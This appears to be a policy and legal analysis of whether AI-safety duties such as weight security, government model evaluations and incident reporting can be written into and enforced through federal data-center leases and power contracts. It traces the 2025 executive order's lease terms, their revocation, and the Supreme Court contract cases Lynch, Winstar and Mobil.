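# Enforceability of safety obligations in federal land leases and power contracts for AI data centers

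## What could a federal lease or power contract oblige an AI developer to do?

Companies train and run AI models in data centers, which hold specialized chips and can draw as much electricity as a city. The United States government owns land suitable for data centers, and since 2025 several federal agencies have offered parts of it on long leases. In March 2026 the Army picked two companies to negotiate leases for sites in Texas and Utah. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) gives the lease length as 50 years. In November the Army invited proposals for nine other bases, on 25-year leases that could be extended, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The government also sells electricity through utilities it owns, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority.

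A federal lease or power contract could include safety obligations, which are duties on an AI developer meant to reduce serious harm, such as guarding its models against theft, letting the government test them, or reporting incidents. These would matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the state of the art. Much of the worry concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

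In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to seek lease terms of this kind (Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025). President Trump revoked that order six months later but kept the policy of putting data centers on federal land (Akin Gump, *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*). Whether the same duties would have lasted longer in a signed contract depends partly on how contracts differ from the other ways a government can impose a duty.

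### Orders, regulations, statutes and contracts

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and that a later president can generally revoke it. Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, was issued in October 2023. The new president, who needed nobody's consent, revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack.

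A regulation that an agency issues under powers from Congress binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. If the Commerce Department wanted to require every company that trains models above a certain size to report stolen weights within 72 hours, it would have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. Harvard EELP's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes this procedure. A later administration that wanted to repeal the rule would generally have to follow the same steps, although Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* covers an exception for "good cause". Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?* notes that a new president and Congress can sometimes repeal a rule faster together, under the Congressional Review Act.

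A president cannot repeal or amend a statute alone, a point that the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?* quotes from the same research service. One such statute, 10 U.S.C. 2667, allows the military departments to lease out land they are not currently using but want to keep, through what is known as an enhanced use lease. Such statutes also limit what an agency can sign, because an agency can lease land only where Congress has authorized it.

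A contract generally binds only the parties who sign it. If a lease between the Army and a builder includes a security duty, the builder owes that duty to the Army, but the operator of a neighboring data center does not. Neither side can change the lease alone. A side that ends the lease without a right to do so normally owes the other compensation, although the federal government has some ways to end a lease that a private landlord lacks. The two sides can agree to change any term at any time, and a lessee would seldom object to losing a duty it never wanted.

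### Who signs what

The company that signs a federal lease is often not the company that trains the AI. At two Army sites, neither prospective lessee is a frontier developer. Carlyle, at Fort Bliss in Texas, is an investment firm, and CyrusOne, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, is a data-center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage. Under the plan in the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), each company would finance, build, operate and eventually dismantle its data center, while the Army Corps of Engineers negotiates the lease.

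The Energy Department's Paducah site in Kentucky involves a longer chain of companies. Brookfield, an investment company, will develop and operate the campus. NextEra Energy will build and own the power plants. One cooperative will supply wholesale electricity, and another will sell it retail. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names all of these companies but no AI developer.

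A chain of agreements that does reach a frontier developer is forming in Pike County, Ohio, around another former uranium enrichment plant. Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centers, and that OpenAI will rent about 8 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years. The contracts cover 17 buildings, each with its own lease to an OpenAI affiliate, according to Salley (2026) in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*. SB Energy has raised more than $17 billion from over 25 banks and other lenders, according to its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a filing for help with federal permits. The chipmaker Nvidia is backing OpenAI with a guarantee of up to $105 billion that covers 4.25 gigawatts of the campus, SiliconANGLE reported.

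Salley found that SB Energy expects a substantial majority of the Ohio project's buildings to stand outside the federal property, although officials announced the project as a development on federal land. According to the permit filing, the complex is on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. The buildings there would have no federal lease that could include a safety term.

A typical site on federal land would have these parties, though one company can fill several of the roles:

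| Party | Role | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord agency | Manages the land | Ground lease with the lessee |
| Lessee | Builds and usually owns the data center | Ground lease, loan agreement, power contract, and a lease or service contract with whoever uses the building |
| Lender | Pays for much of the construction | Loan agreement with the lessee, often with the lease as security |
| Power supplier | Generates or delivers electricity | Power contract, usually with the lessee |
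| Cloud operator (at some sites) | Runs the chips and rents out computing | Lease with the lessee, service contract with the developer |
| Frontier developer | Trains and runs the models | Service contract with the cloud operator, or a building lease from the lessee |

No contract in the table is between the landlord agency and the frontier developer. To impose a duty on the developer, the agency needs either a flow-down clause, which makes the lessee impose the same duty on its subtenants, customers and contractors, or an agreement that the developer signs itself. Local officials in Ohio tried a third approach in draft terms published in November 2026, which define the "Company" to include SB Energy's tenants, operators, successors and assigns (Pike County, 2026). The definition shows that the officials intend to cover these parties, but it does not by itself bind a tenant that never signs.

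### Where the electricity comes from

The government can have three roles in a site's power supply. When a federal utility serves the data center, the government is the seller and can write conditions into the supply contract, as it could into a lease.

The federal government is a buyer when a military base takes electricity from a plant that the lessee has built. The Air Force has asked for first refusal on such power during a grid outage and would negotiate any purchase separately from the lease, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The Army's November offer excludes proposals for data centers without power plants and requires a site that can restore power within an hour of a grid failure and maintain it for at least 14 days, Cook reported.

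In the remaining arrangement, a private supplier serves a site on federal land and the government is not a party to the power contract. Paducah will work this way. The Kentucky Public Service Commission, a state regulator, must still approve its power agreement.

Some sites do not yet fit any of these. In April 2026 the Army had not decided how to power a Fort Bliss data center projected to need 3 gigawatts, and had not formally requested power from the local utility, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a securities filing in which SB Energy says it expects the gas plants for the Ohio campus to belong to a vehicle owned jointly by the US Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation. The filing also discloses that SB Energy has no agreement with any government body on the plants. If the plan holds, the federal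 government will partly own the power supply for buildings that are mostly on private land.

### Four kinds of safety obligation

Securing weights and hardware is the duty closest to what landlords already ask for. A lease could require the lessee and its tenants to follow a named standard for locks, networks, staff vetting and equipment. Failing to meet that standard, for example by keeping an unencrypted copy of the weights on a shared server, would be a breach. If the lease instead required the lessee to prevent theft, the theft itself would be the breach. Federal land leases commonly give the agency inspection rights (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*). An inspector could therefore check the fences and doors, but checking who can read which files would require an audit of the access records. Theft is even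 harder to notice, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. A developer may also keep copies of the same weights in several data centers, and a clause limited to the leased premises would protect only the copy there.

A lease could also give evaluators access to a model before its release, so that a government office could test it for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems. Such access is now voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the order President Trump signed in June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models. A contract could make access a duty with a deadline. Refusing or delaying access would then breach the contract, and the evaluator would know at once, which makes this the easiest of the four duties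 to police. The evaluator would find it much harder to tell whether the tested model was the same one the company was using in-house.

Reporting duties cover incidents and ownership. Incidents include break-ins and models acting outside their instructions. A developer breaches this duty by reporting late, falsely or not at all, and an outsider can hardly notice a missing report without already knowing about the incident. Ownership reports cover who has invested in the site or in the models that run there. This information is easier to trace, at least for companies that sell shares to the public. SB Energy's securities filing, for example, revealed Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio.

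Doran and colleagues note that incident reporting and audit rights are already common in federal procurement contracts, in which the government is the customer. But the U.S. Air Force expects the data centers on its bases to serve mainly commercial users and does not promise to use them itself, so a lease would include those terms only if someone wrote them in.

Limits on training or deployment would restrict a developer's business the most. A developer might promise not to train a model above a certain size until an earlier one had passed its tests, or not to release a model that had failed them. Anyone can see a public release, but a training run is far harder to detect from electricity use, because chips also use electricity when they answer customers' questions. The developer could also keep the promise at the leased site and train the model somewhere else. None of the lease terms listed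 in the January 2025 order limited training. The June 2026 order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing for the development or release of models. That statement may not rule out limits that a lessee accepts in a negotiation, since these are arguably not licensing, but it suggests that the present administration would not ask for them.

### A sample clause

The following clause is invented. Suppose the Army leases land to a builder, which rents the finished data center to a frontier developer.

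> (a) The Lessee shall protect all model weights stored on the Premises as the Security Standard requires, and shall require every subtenant, customer and contractor with access to them to do the same.
>
> (b) The Lessee shall report any unauthorized access to those weights to the Agency within 72 hours of discovering it.
>
> (c) If the Lessee breaches (a) or (b), the Agency may give written notice of default. The Lessee then has 30 days to cure the default.
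>
> (d) If the Lessee has not cured the default within that time, the Agency may terminate this Lease, claim damages, or both.
>
> (e) The Agency waives a right under this clause only in a signed writing, and not by delay or by accepting rent.

Paragraphs (a) and (b) contain covenants, which are promises to do or not do something for as long as the lease runs. The second half of (a) is the flow-down clause. Suppose an Army inspector finds an unencrypted copy of the developer's weights on a server that outside contractors can access. The builder is in breach even if it never touched the file, because it promised the Army that the weights on the premises would be safe.

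That breach is a default, which gives the Army a contractual remedy, and the Army's notice starts the 30-day cure period. If the builder gets the developer to encrypt the file and shut the contractors out within ten days, it has cured the default, and the Army cannot terminate over it. If somebody had already copied the weights, the wording leaves room to argue about whether those steps cure the default, because they cannot undo the theft. A careful drafter would make an actual theft a default with no cure period.

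Cure works much better for monetary defaults, because a tenant that has missed the rent can pay it. Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's Ohio leases, for example, takes effect on certain insolvencies or on an "uncured monetary default", a phrase Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the filing.

If the lease is terminated, the builder loses its right to the land. The developer's rights derive from the builder's, so it would normally lose them too unless the Army had agreed otherwise. Termination under (d) requires a breach, but some leases also let the landlord revoke them at will, without showing a breach. SB Energy's leases also let the tenant terminate in some cases when the project misses its milestones.

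Damages are money meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. They are easy to calculate for unpaid rent but not for the unencrypted file, because the Army has received its rent and its loss as landlord may be close to nothing, even if the danger to the public is large. Parties who foresee this difficulty can agree on liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance for a stated breach.

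A party can waive a right by agreeing to give it up or by not using it. If the Army found the open server in March, did nothing, took the rent for two years and only then served notice, the builder could argue that the Army had waived its right to object. Paragraph (e) weakens that argument but does not require the Army to act. Under (c) and (d), the Army may give notice and may terminate, but it may also do neither.

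## What happened to the safety terms ordered for federal AI sites in 2025?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find land for data centers capable of training frontier models, invite proposals from companies, and lease the land on terms that included several safety obligations. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, apparently before either department had chosen a lessee, so almost certainly no signed lease included those terms. The order that replaced it makes federal land available for data centers but includes none of those safety obligations.

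### The lease terms in section 4(h)

Section 4(h) of the order lists ten requirements for the lease or contract terms. Four of them, numbered (iv) to (vii) in the Federal Register (2025), are wholly or partly safety obligations. The other six concern matters such as construction dates, clean power and American-made chips.

Term (iv) is the most concrete. Lessees would have had to follow technical standards for the cyber, physical and supply-chain security of equipment, data and other property, including model weights, "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored at the site". The Commerce Department was to pick the standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI Safety Institute, a small office within NIST that tested models. The word "developed" could have extended the obligation beyond the site. If a company trained a model on an Army base in Texas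 and then copied the weights to a private data center in Virginia, the order's wording would arguably cover the Virginia copy because the company developed the weights on the base. A clause limited to the premises would not cover that copy.

Some of the standards did not exist yet. The order directed the AI Safety Institute to write security guidelines for frontier training and to keep improving them, so a lessee signing in mid-2025 could not have known everything it would later have to do. The order also did not specify whether a lease should fix the standards as they stood at signing or follow each new version.

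Term (v) required companies that owned or operated a frontier data center to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models at the site. The government would use this work to assess national security risks and other significant risks from the models. A memorandum of understanding records how two parties intend to work together and is often not binding. The order set no date for the tests and no pass mark, and it did not require a developer to withhold a model that performed badly. A lessee that signed the memorandum and then took months to answer the evaluators would have complied with the wording of term (v), unless the memorandum itself required more.

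Term (vi) required lessees to report who had invested in the site and in the models running there, and to limit the involvement of anyone the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Energy objected to on national security grounds. This gave the government more control than the evaluation term did, because an official could have told a lessee to keep a particular investor out.

Term (vii) covered both safety and the supply of AI for national security. It required lessees to help advance the use of AI for national security, "with appropriate safeguards", and to work with the government on regularly recurring assessments of the national security implications of models developed on federal sites. It would also have committed lessees, where appropriate, to giving the government access to those models for national security work at market rates or better. Because the assessments would have recurred,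 a model that had changed since its first test could at least have been tested again.

Section 4(h) does not mention default, termination or damages, so whoever drafted each lease would have had to supply the remedies. Among the order's lease provisions, only the next subsection, 4(i), mentions penalties. It required the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations within a year on protecting the computing hardware at AI sites on Defense Department land. The regulations had to include high-impact security standards from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, through which the government vets cloud services, and "appropriate penalties consistent with applicable authorities". The Secretary had to review the regulations at least once a year. The Energy Department had to impose substantively the same requirements on its own sites, as far as the law allowed.

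These penalties would have covered only part of the list. A company that guarded its chips badly could have faced one, but a company that stopped cooperating with the AI Safety Institute would not have, because it would not have broken a hardware regulation. Section 4(i) links the regulations to "subsection 4(g)(iv)", a criterion for choosing between applicants, but it was probably meant to cite 4(h)(iv), the security standards.

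### Who would have been bound, and how firmly

The order required each Secretary to impose the terms only as far as they were consistent with the department's legal authority and with national defense, national security or the public interest. A Secretary who feared that the evaluation memorandum would drive away bidders could have left it out and argued that this served the public interest. A new administration could therefore have dropped many of the terms without revoking the order.

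The terms might also have missed the companies that train models, because they mostly apply to "non-Federal parties". AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) reproduces the definitions, which limit that phrase to private entities that contract with the Defense or Energy Department after winning a site. The order generally allowed one company to own a data center and another to operate it, and it let the winners bring in contractors. If an investment firm had signed the lease and rented the building to a frontier developer, the firm would have owed the government a memorandum about evaluating models it had not trained and probably could not access. A flow-down clause could have solved this, but section 4(h) does not require one.

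The departments would also have had some influence before the lease stage. The order told them to ask applicants to describe the frontier training they planned and the security measures they proposed, including rules on which staff could have access, again only where the Secretaries agreed that this was useful. Safety and security measures were then one of sixteen criteria for picking winners. A company might well have promised more while competing for a site than it would have accepted in later negotiations, but those promises would have bound the winner only if the lease repeated or referred to them.

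### Six months in force

The order gave each department until February 28, 2025 to identify at least three sites, if possible, and until March 31 to invite proposals, which companies would have 30 days to submit. By June 30 the departments had to announce the winners and produce frameworks for their lease applications. The hardware regulations were due by January 14, 2026. The targets were to begin construction by the start of 2026 and have the data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

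All of these dates fell after President Trump took office. The security standards in term (iv) were supposed to draw partly on guidelines that NIST developed under Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked on his first day. But he left Executive Order 14141 in place for another six months, during which his officials were responsible for carrying it out.

The Energy Department did some of the work. In April 2025 it identified 16 federal sites that could host data centers, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). It also issued a request for information, which asks companies for their views without committing anyone. It was supposed to invite proposals by March 31, but it had still not done so for its four preferred sites on July 24, the day after the revocation. In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI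 Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), published that day, the department named the four sites and promised solicitations "in the coming months".

The military was no further along. When the Army picked companies for Fort Bliss and Dugway in March 2026, eight months after the revocation, Bloomberg Law described them as the first group that would build data centers on military bases. These dates make it very unlikely that any lease carried the 2025 terms, though this is an inference from the timeline that neither department has confirmed. Officials may have drafted a framework containing the terms by June 30, but a draft would not bind a lessee.

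The hardware regulations had even less chance of taking effect, because their deadline came almost six months after the order that called for them was revoked. Nobody had occasion to test whether, under contract law, safety terms in a signed lease would have outlasted the revocation.

### The revocation and the reasons for it

President Trump's replacement, Executive Order 14318, revokes the earlier order in a single sentence. The rest of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), aims to get data centers built faster. It directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites. It also directs the Secretary of Defense to identify suitable land on military installations and lease it competitively, under 10 U.S.C. 2667 or other laws, "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means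 keeping troops and bases safe, so the phrase has little to do with a model's capabilities or the risk of its theft. The section on federal land does not mention model weights, evaluations or investors.

Besides offering companies land, the new order calls for financial support for large projects, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces. The government could in principle attach safety obligations to that support too, but the order does not direct it to do so.

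The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by saying that the old order burdened developers with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". That description is fair on climate. One of the ten lease terms required new clean power to match a data center's electricity use hour by hour, and another required lessees to look into clean energy sources such as geothermal power. None of the ten mentions diversity, although the selection criteria did favor high labor standards and benefits to the local community. The fact sheet does not mention the security and evaluation terms, so it gives no reason for dropping them.

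The president could have cut the clean-power terms and kept the rest, since they are separate items on the list. But the critics who appear in coverage of the program have mostly focused on issues other than model weights. *Pentagon's Military Base Data Center Plans Draw Congressional Scrutiny* (Prior, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress had raised the energy and water use of data centers on bases. Shortly before the Army's November offer, the advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause in building data centers on public land, according to Cook. A resident near Fort Bliss told In These Times, in *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, that the project would burden civilian communities without real benefit to them.

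The administration may dislike mandatory conditions on AI companies. The new order's opening section mentions the aim of easing regulatory burdens, which would count equally against a compulsory evaluation memorandum and a clean-power rule. This explanation also fits the administration's choice of a voluntary framework in June 2026.

### Which leases exist

By early December 2026, the government had offered or assigned many more sites than anticipated in the 2025 order. The table lists the main sites and the stage each had reached when the agency or the press reported on it.

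| Site | Agency | Company | Planned size | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Army | Carlyle | About 1,384 acres, 2.5 to 3 gigawatts | Conditional selection, March 2026 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Army | CyrusOne | About 1,201 acres, 1 gigawatt | Conditional selection, March 2026 |
| Savannah River Site, South Carolina | Energy | Amentum | 1-gigawatt data center, about 2 gigawatts of generation | Selection for negotiations, July 2026 |
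| Paducah, Kentucky | Energy | Brookfield | | Partnership announcement, 2026 |
| Idaho National Laboratory; Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Energy | | | Choice of sites, July 2025 |
| Eight Air Force and Space Force sites | Air Force | | | Invitations to developers, from 2025 |
| Nine further bases | Army | | | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

Dugway has no final lease. The U.S. Army said in March that the selections opened a period of exclusive negotiation and that "the deal is not yet final". Banta (2026), in *The Army greenlit a large data center in Tooele County*, reported on December 6 that Tooele County, Utah, listed the project as conditional and that CyrusOne and the Army still had no final deal.

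It is less clear whether the Fort Bliss lease has been signed. On December 7 In These Times reported that the land "has been leased" to Carlyle. That sentence follows a reference to another journalist's count, in which two of the military's data-center projects are real deals and most of the others only proposals. If the second deal is Dugway, the count treats a conditional selection as a deal, and it may do the same for Fort Bliss. The Army's March announcement does not record a signed lease for Fort Bliss, but the Army expects the site to start operating in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, so an early signature would make sense. Until the Army or Carlyle confirms a signed lease, it is safer to treat it as unsettled.

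The Army will not invest in the two projects, but in return for its land it will be entitled to a percentage of each facility's capacity, according to Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*. The Army would then be a user of the computers as well as the landlord, and might want security terms for its own data. Those terms would not necessarily protect a commercial tenant's model weights in the same building.

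At Savannah River, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration chose the government contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. The agency said the choice "does not constitute a final lease award" and that any agreement would depend on permits, safety and security evaluations and other federal approvals. It did not say that those evaluations would cover AI models, and at a nuclear site the phrase more naturally refers to the facility. Paducah has a named developer and named power suppliers, but the partnership announcement does not show that the parties have signed a ground lease.

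The Air Force began in 2025 with five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. It later sought developers for three sites in Alaska. In *以土地换算力* (roughly "Land for Computing Power"), 李 reported in 2026 that most of the newer military projects were still in solicitation and evaluation, without formal contracts.

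No lease can be signed yet for the Army's nine further sites. The Army issued its request for proposals on November 19, and companies have until January 18, 2027 to respond, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). The bases are in nine states and range from large posts such as Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas to the Sierra Army Depot in California. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies the backup power requirement as the catch for developers.

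Fort Bliss is the only site in the table with a published report of a signed lease, and that report is doubtful. The building leases for OpenAI in Ohio are between private companies, so the government is not the landlord.

Data centers may also be built on other public land. Land records show 35 data-center-related developments under consideration, 17 connected with campuses and 13 with broader AI infrastructure, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*. The 2025 terms might not have applied to these projects even if the order had survived. Section 4(h) covered data centers on Defense and Energy Department land, and the order assigned the Interior Department, which manages most other federal land, to find sites for clean power.

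### Proposals to bring safety terms back

The 2026 federal measure closest to the lost evaluation term is the executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed on June 2. It calls for a framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". Developers would then give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. An earlier outline would have allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

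This framework is broader than the 2025 memorandum because it is open to developers wherever they train, so a company could not avoid it merely by moving a model off federal land. It is also weaker, because no company has to join and a developer that refuses does not lose a lease. The 2025 order assigned evaluations to the AI Safety Institute, while the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigns them to the Treasury and to the defense and homeland security departments, which act through the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST has a consulting role.

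An agency could connect the two approaches by making participation in the voluntary framework a condition of a lease, though the June order includes no such proposal. A developer might object that this turns a voluntary program into a requirement. The agency could answer that developers are not required to lease land on a military base.

Congress has concentrated on permits and local effects. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, overhauls federal permitting and could speed up data centers and pipelines, according to Banta. In October, Senator John Curtis of Utah introduced two bills with a Democratic cosponsor, Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware. One, which passed the Senate in November, would have the Energy Department help state and local governments learn how a data center might affect their communities. The other would require the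 Environmental Protection Agency to publish information on the environmental impact of existing data centers. As Banta describes them, both bills deal mainly with data centers' effects on their surroundings, and neither would add AI safety terms to a lease.

The agencies may be able to restore some of the terms without a new law or order. Executive Order 14318 does not forbid safety obligations in a lease, and it lets the Secretary of Defense decide when leasing is necessary or desirable. Negotiations at Dugway and Savannah River were still open at the time of the latest reports, so the Army and the Energy Department could ask for a clause on model weight security or evaluations before signing. After signing, they would need the lessee's consent to add one, and the lessee could ask for something in return, such as lower rent.

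## Can a later administration cancel or rewrite a signed lease?

A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but cannot end a signed lease that way. If the government breaks a lease, it normally has to pay the lessee for the loss, though often it has to do nothing more. Congress can also still change the law that applies on the leased land. The Supreme Court set these limits in cases about veterans' insurance, failing savings banks and offshore oil. Applying them to AI data centers is an inference, because the disputes so far have concerned other industries.

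### Why contracts bind the government

During the First World War, the government sold soldiers death and disability insurance for a monthly premium. In March 1933, during the Depression, Congress repealed the laws behind one kind of policy without compensating the beneficiaries. Some of them sued, and in *Lynch v. United States* (1934) the U.S. Supreme Court sided with them. It held that valid contracts with the government are property protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that Congress could not cancel them simply to save money.

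The Court contrasted the policies with military pensions, which Congress could cut at any time because they were gifts rather than contractual rights. The same distinction would probably apply to a data center lease. The builder would have a contractual right to occupy the land for 25 years, but an official's public assurance that permits would come quickly would not create one unless the lease included it.

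*Lynch* left the government two possible ways to avoid a contract. The Court said Congress might be able to annul one under the police power (the power to protect public health and safety) or "some other paramount power", but it did not need to decide when. It also confirmed that nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and that Congress can withdraw that consent even after the government has signed. A lessee would then have a valid right but no court to enforce it in. Congress gave general consent to contract suits in 1887, in what is now called the Tucker Act. Withdrawing it for AI leases would be legally possible but would probably frighten other companies that do business with the government.

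### Two defenses when the law changes

The government rarely repudiates a contract as openly as it did in 1933. More often, a law that Congress passes for some wider purpose bars the government from keeping an earlier promise. *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on who pays when that happens.

In the 1980s hundreds of savings and loan institutions (thrifts) failed. The federal agency that insured their deposits did not have the money to close them all, so regulators encouraged healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones. As an inducement, they let a buyer treat the gap between what it paid and what the failed thrift's assets were worth as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it toward its required capital. Congress prohibited this in 1989. Regulators seized and liquidated two of the three thrifts in the case for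 having too little capital, and the third survived by raising private money.

In *Winstar*, seven of the nine justices held the government liable for breach of contract. They disagreed on the reasoning, so the result is stronger precedent than the legal tests in the opinions. The government relied on two main defenses, which a later administration would probably also raise against an AI lessee.

Under the unmistakability rule, a court will not find that the government has given up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax or regulate, unless the contract does so in unmistakable terms. Justice Souter's lead opinion gives the example of an Indian tribe that leased land to oil companies in return for royalties and later taxed the oil. The tribe had kept its power to tax because the leases did not mention taxes.

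Souter, writing for four justices on this point, held that the rule did not defeat the thrifts' claim because they accepted that Congress could change the law and asked only for the money they had lost, not for an exemption from the 1989 act. They based the claim on the regulators' promise to bear the risk of such a change. Three other justices, in an opinion by Justice Scalia, thought the rule applied but found the government's promise clear enough to satisfy it.

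The other defense was the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government does not have to pay for failing to perform a contract if a "public and general" act it took as a lawmaker prevented performance. In the classic case, the government had agreed to ship a buyer's silk, but a general embargo on silk shipments then stopped it. The government was excused because a private shipper would have been excused too.

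Three justices in *Winstar* thought the 1989 law was not public and general in this sense, because one of its main effects was to release the government from its own contracts. Members of Congress had openly debated whether they were going back on those agreements. Justice O'Connor did not join that reasoning, but she did join Justice Souter's alternative argument that even a general law would not have excused the government, because new capital rules were foreseeable and the contracts had assigned that risk to the government.

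### A lease that Congress blocked

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), the government was the landlord, so the case is closer to a data center lease than *Winstar*, which was about accounting promises. In 1981 the oil companies Mobil and Marathon paid the government $156 million for ten-year leases off the coast of North Carolina. The leases let the companies seek permission to drill but did not guarantee they would get it. Existing procedures required the Interior Department to approve a satisfactory exploration plan within 30 days.

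A new statute took effect on August 18, 1990, two days before the companies submitted their final plan. It prohibited any approval for at least 13 months. Interior told North Carolina's governor that the plan was "approvable in all respects" but that the new law prevented approval. The delay lasted at least four years. North Carolina also raised its own objection, which might have stopped the project anyway.

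Eight justices held that the government had repudiated the leases and had to return the $156 million. The government argued that the companies had lost nothing, since the state's objection would have blocked them. Justice Breyer answered that the companies were seeking restitution, the return of what they had paid, rather than damages for lost oil. He compared them to someone who buys a lottery ticket and never receives it, who can get a refund without proving that the ticket would have won. Justice Stevens agreed that the government had broken the leases but thought a full refund excessive, and would have awarded at most the loss from the delay.

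Nobody in *Mobil* asked the Court to strike down the statute blocking the drilling, and it stayed in force until Congress repealed it in 1996. The government could therefore block the drilling indefinitely if it returned the money.

The case is weaker authority on the sovereign acts doctrine. A lower court had rejected that defense and the government did not press it again, so the justices did not decide whether it would have worked.

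### A 2027 lease and a 2029 safety rule

Suppose in 2027 the Army leases land to a builder, which rents the finished data center to a frontier developer. The lease requires the builder to protect model weights under a named security standard and to report any theft within 72 hours. In 2029 a new administration wants theft reports within 24 hours and government tests of every frontier model before its release. The government may owe compensation for the change, depending on how it imposes the new duties and on the lease's terms on future rules.

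| Change in 2029 | Would the lessee have to comply? | Would the government owe it money? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute covering all large AI data centers; lease silent on new laws | Yes | Probably not |
| The same statute; lease puts the cost of new laws on the government | Yes | Yes |
| Statute covering only data centers on federal land | Probably | Probably, if the lease had fixed the security duties |
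| Executive order telling the Army to add the duties | Not unless a statute or the lease already allows it | Only if the Army breaks the lease to enforce the order |
| New version of a standard that the lessee agreed to follow as it changed | Yes | Probably not |

The nationwide statute is the easiest case for the government. The lease contains no promise to exempt the builder from new laws, and under the unmistakability rule, a court cannot infer one from its silence. The statute would also look public and general, since it would impose the same duties on a data center on private land in Virginia as on the one on the Army base. The government would still be providing the land, so it is hard to see which promise it would have broken.

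If the lease obliges the government to cover the cost of new safety laws, the builder has a claim much like the thrifts'. If the new tests cost it $20 million, for example, the builder would still have to allow them but could then claim the $20 million. Souter acknowledges in his opinion that such promises can discourage useful regulation by making it more expensive, but answers that all regulation has costs. An agency that may want to raise safety standards later would do better not to make such a promise.

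A statute covering only data centers on federal land would be harder to defend. Nearly all of its effect would fall on the government's own contracts, which troubled three of the justices in *Winstar*. If the 2027 lease was meant to settle the builder's security duties for its whole term, the Army would be changing the bargain after the builder had spent its money. But the builder would still need to show that the lease contained such a promise, and an ordinary covenant to follow one standard is not clearly a promise that no others will ever apply.

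Congress might pass such a statute for reasons other than escaping its bargains. If a foreign intelligence service had copied model weights from an Army site, the government could argue that it was responding to a threat to the public and would save no money by doing so. No decision settles whether that argument would succeed for AI, though *Lynch* helps the government by leaving room for paramount powers. The builder could answer that the government may respond to the threat and still pay for the change, as *Mobil* suggests.

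An executive order would be the weakest way to change the lease, because a president cannot add a term to a contract that a private company has already signed. The Army could ask the builder to amend the lease, or it could use any discretion the lease already gave it, such as over the approval of new subtenants. If the Army instead declared a default because the builder refused the new duties, it would be in breach unless it had another right to end the lease, such as the power to revoke at will that many military leases include.

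Suspending a lease may be easier than canceling it. After President Biden ordered a moratorium on Arctic oil leasing in 2021, a court let the Interior Department suspend signed leases for more than two years.

### Agreeing in advance to future standards

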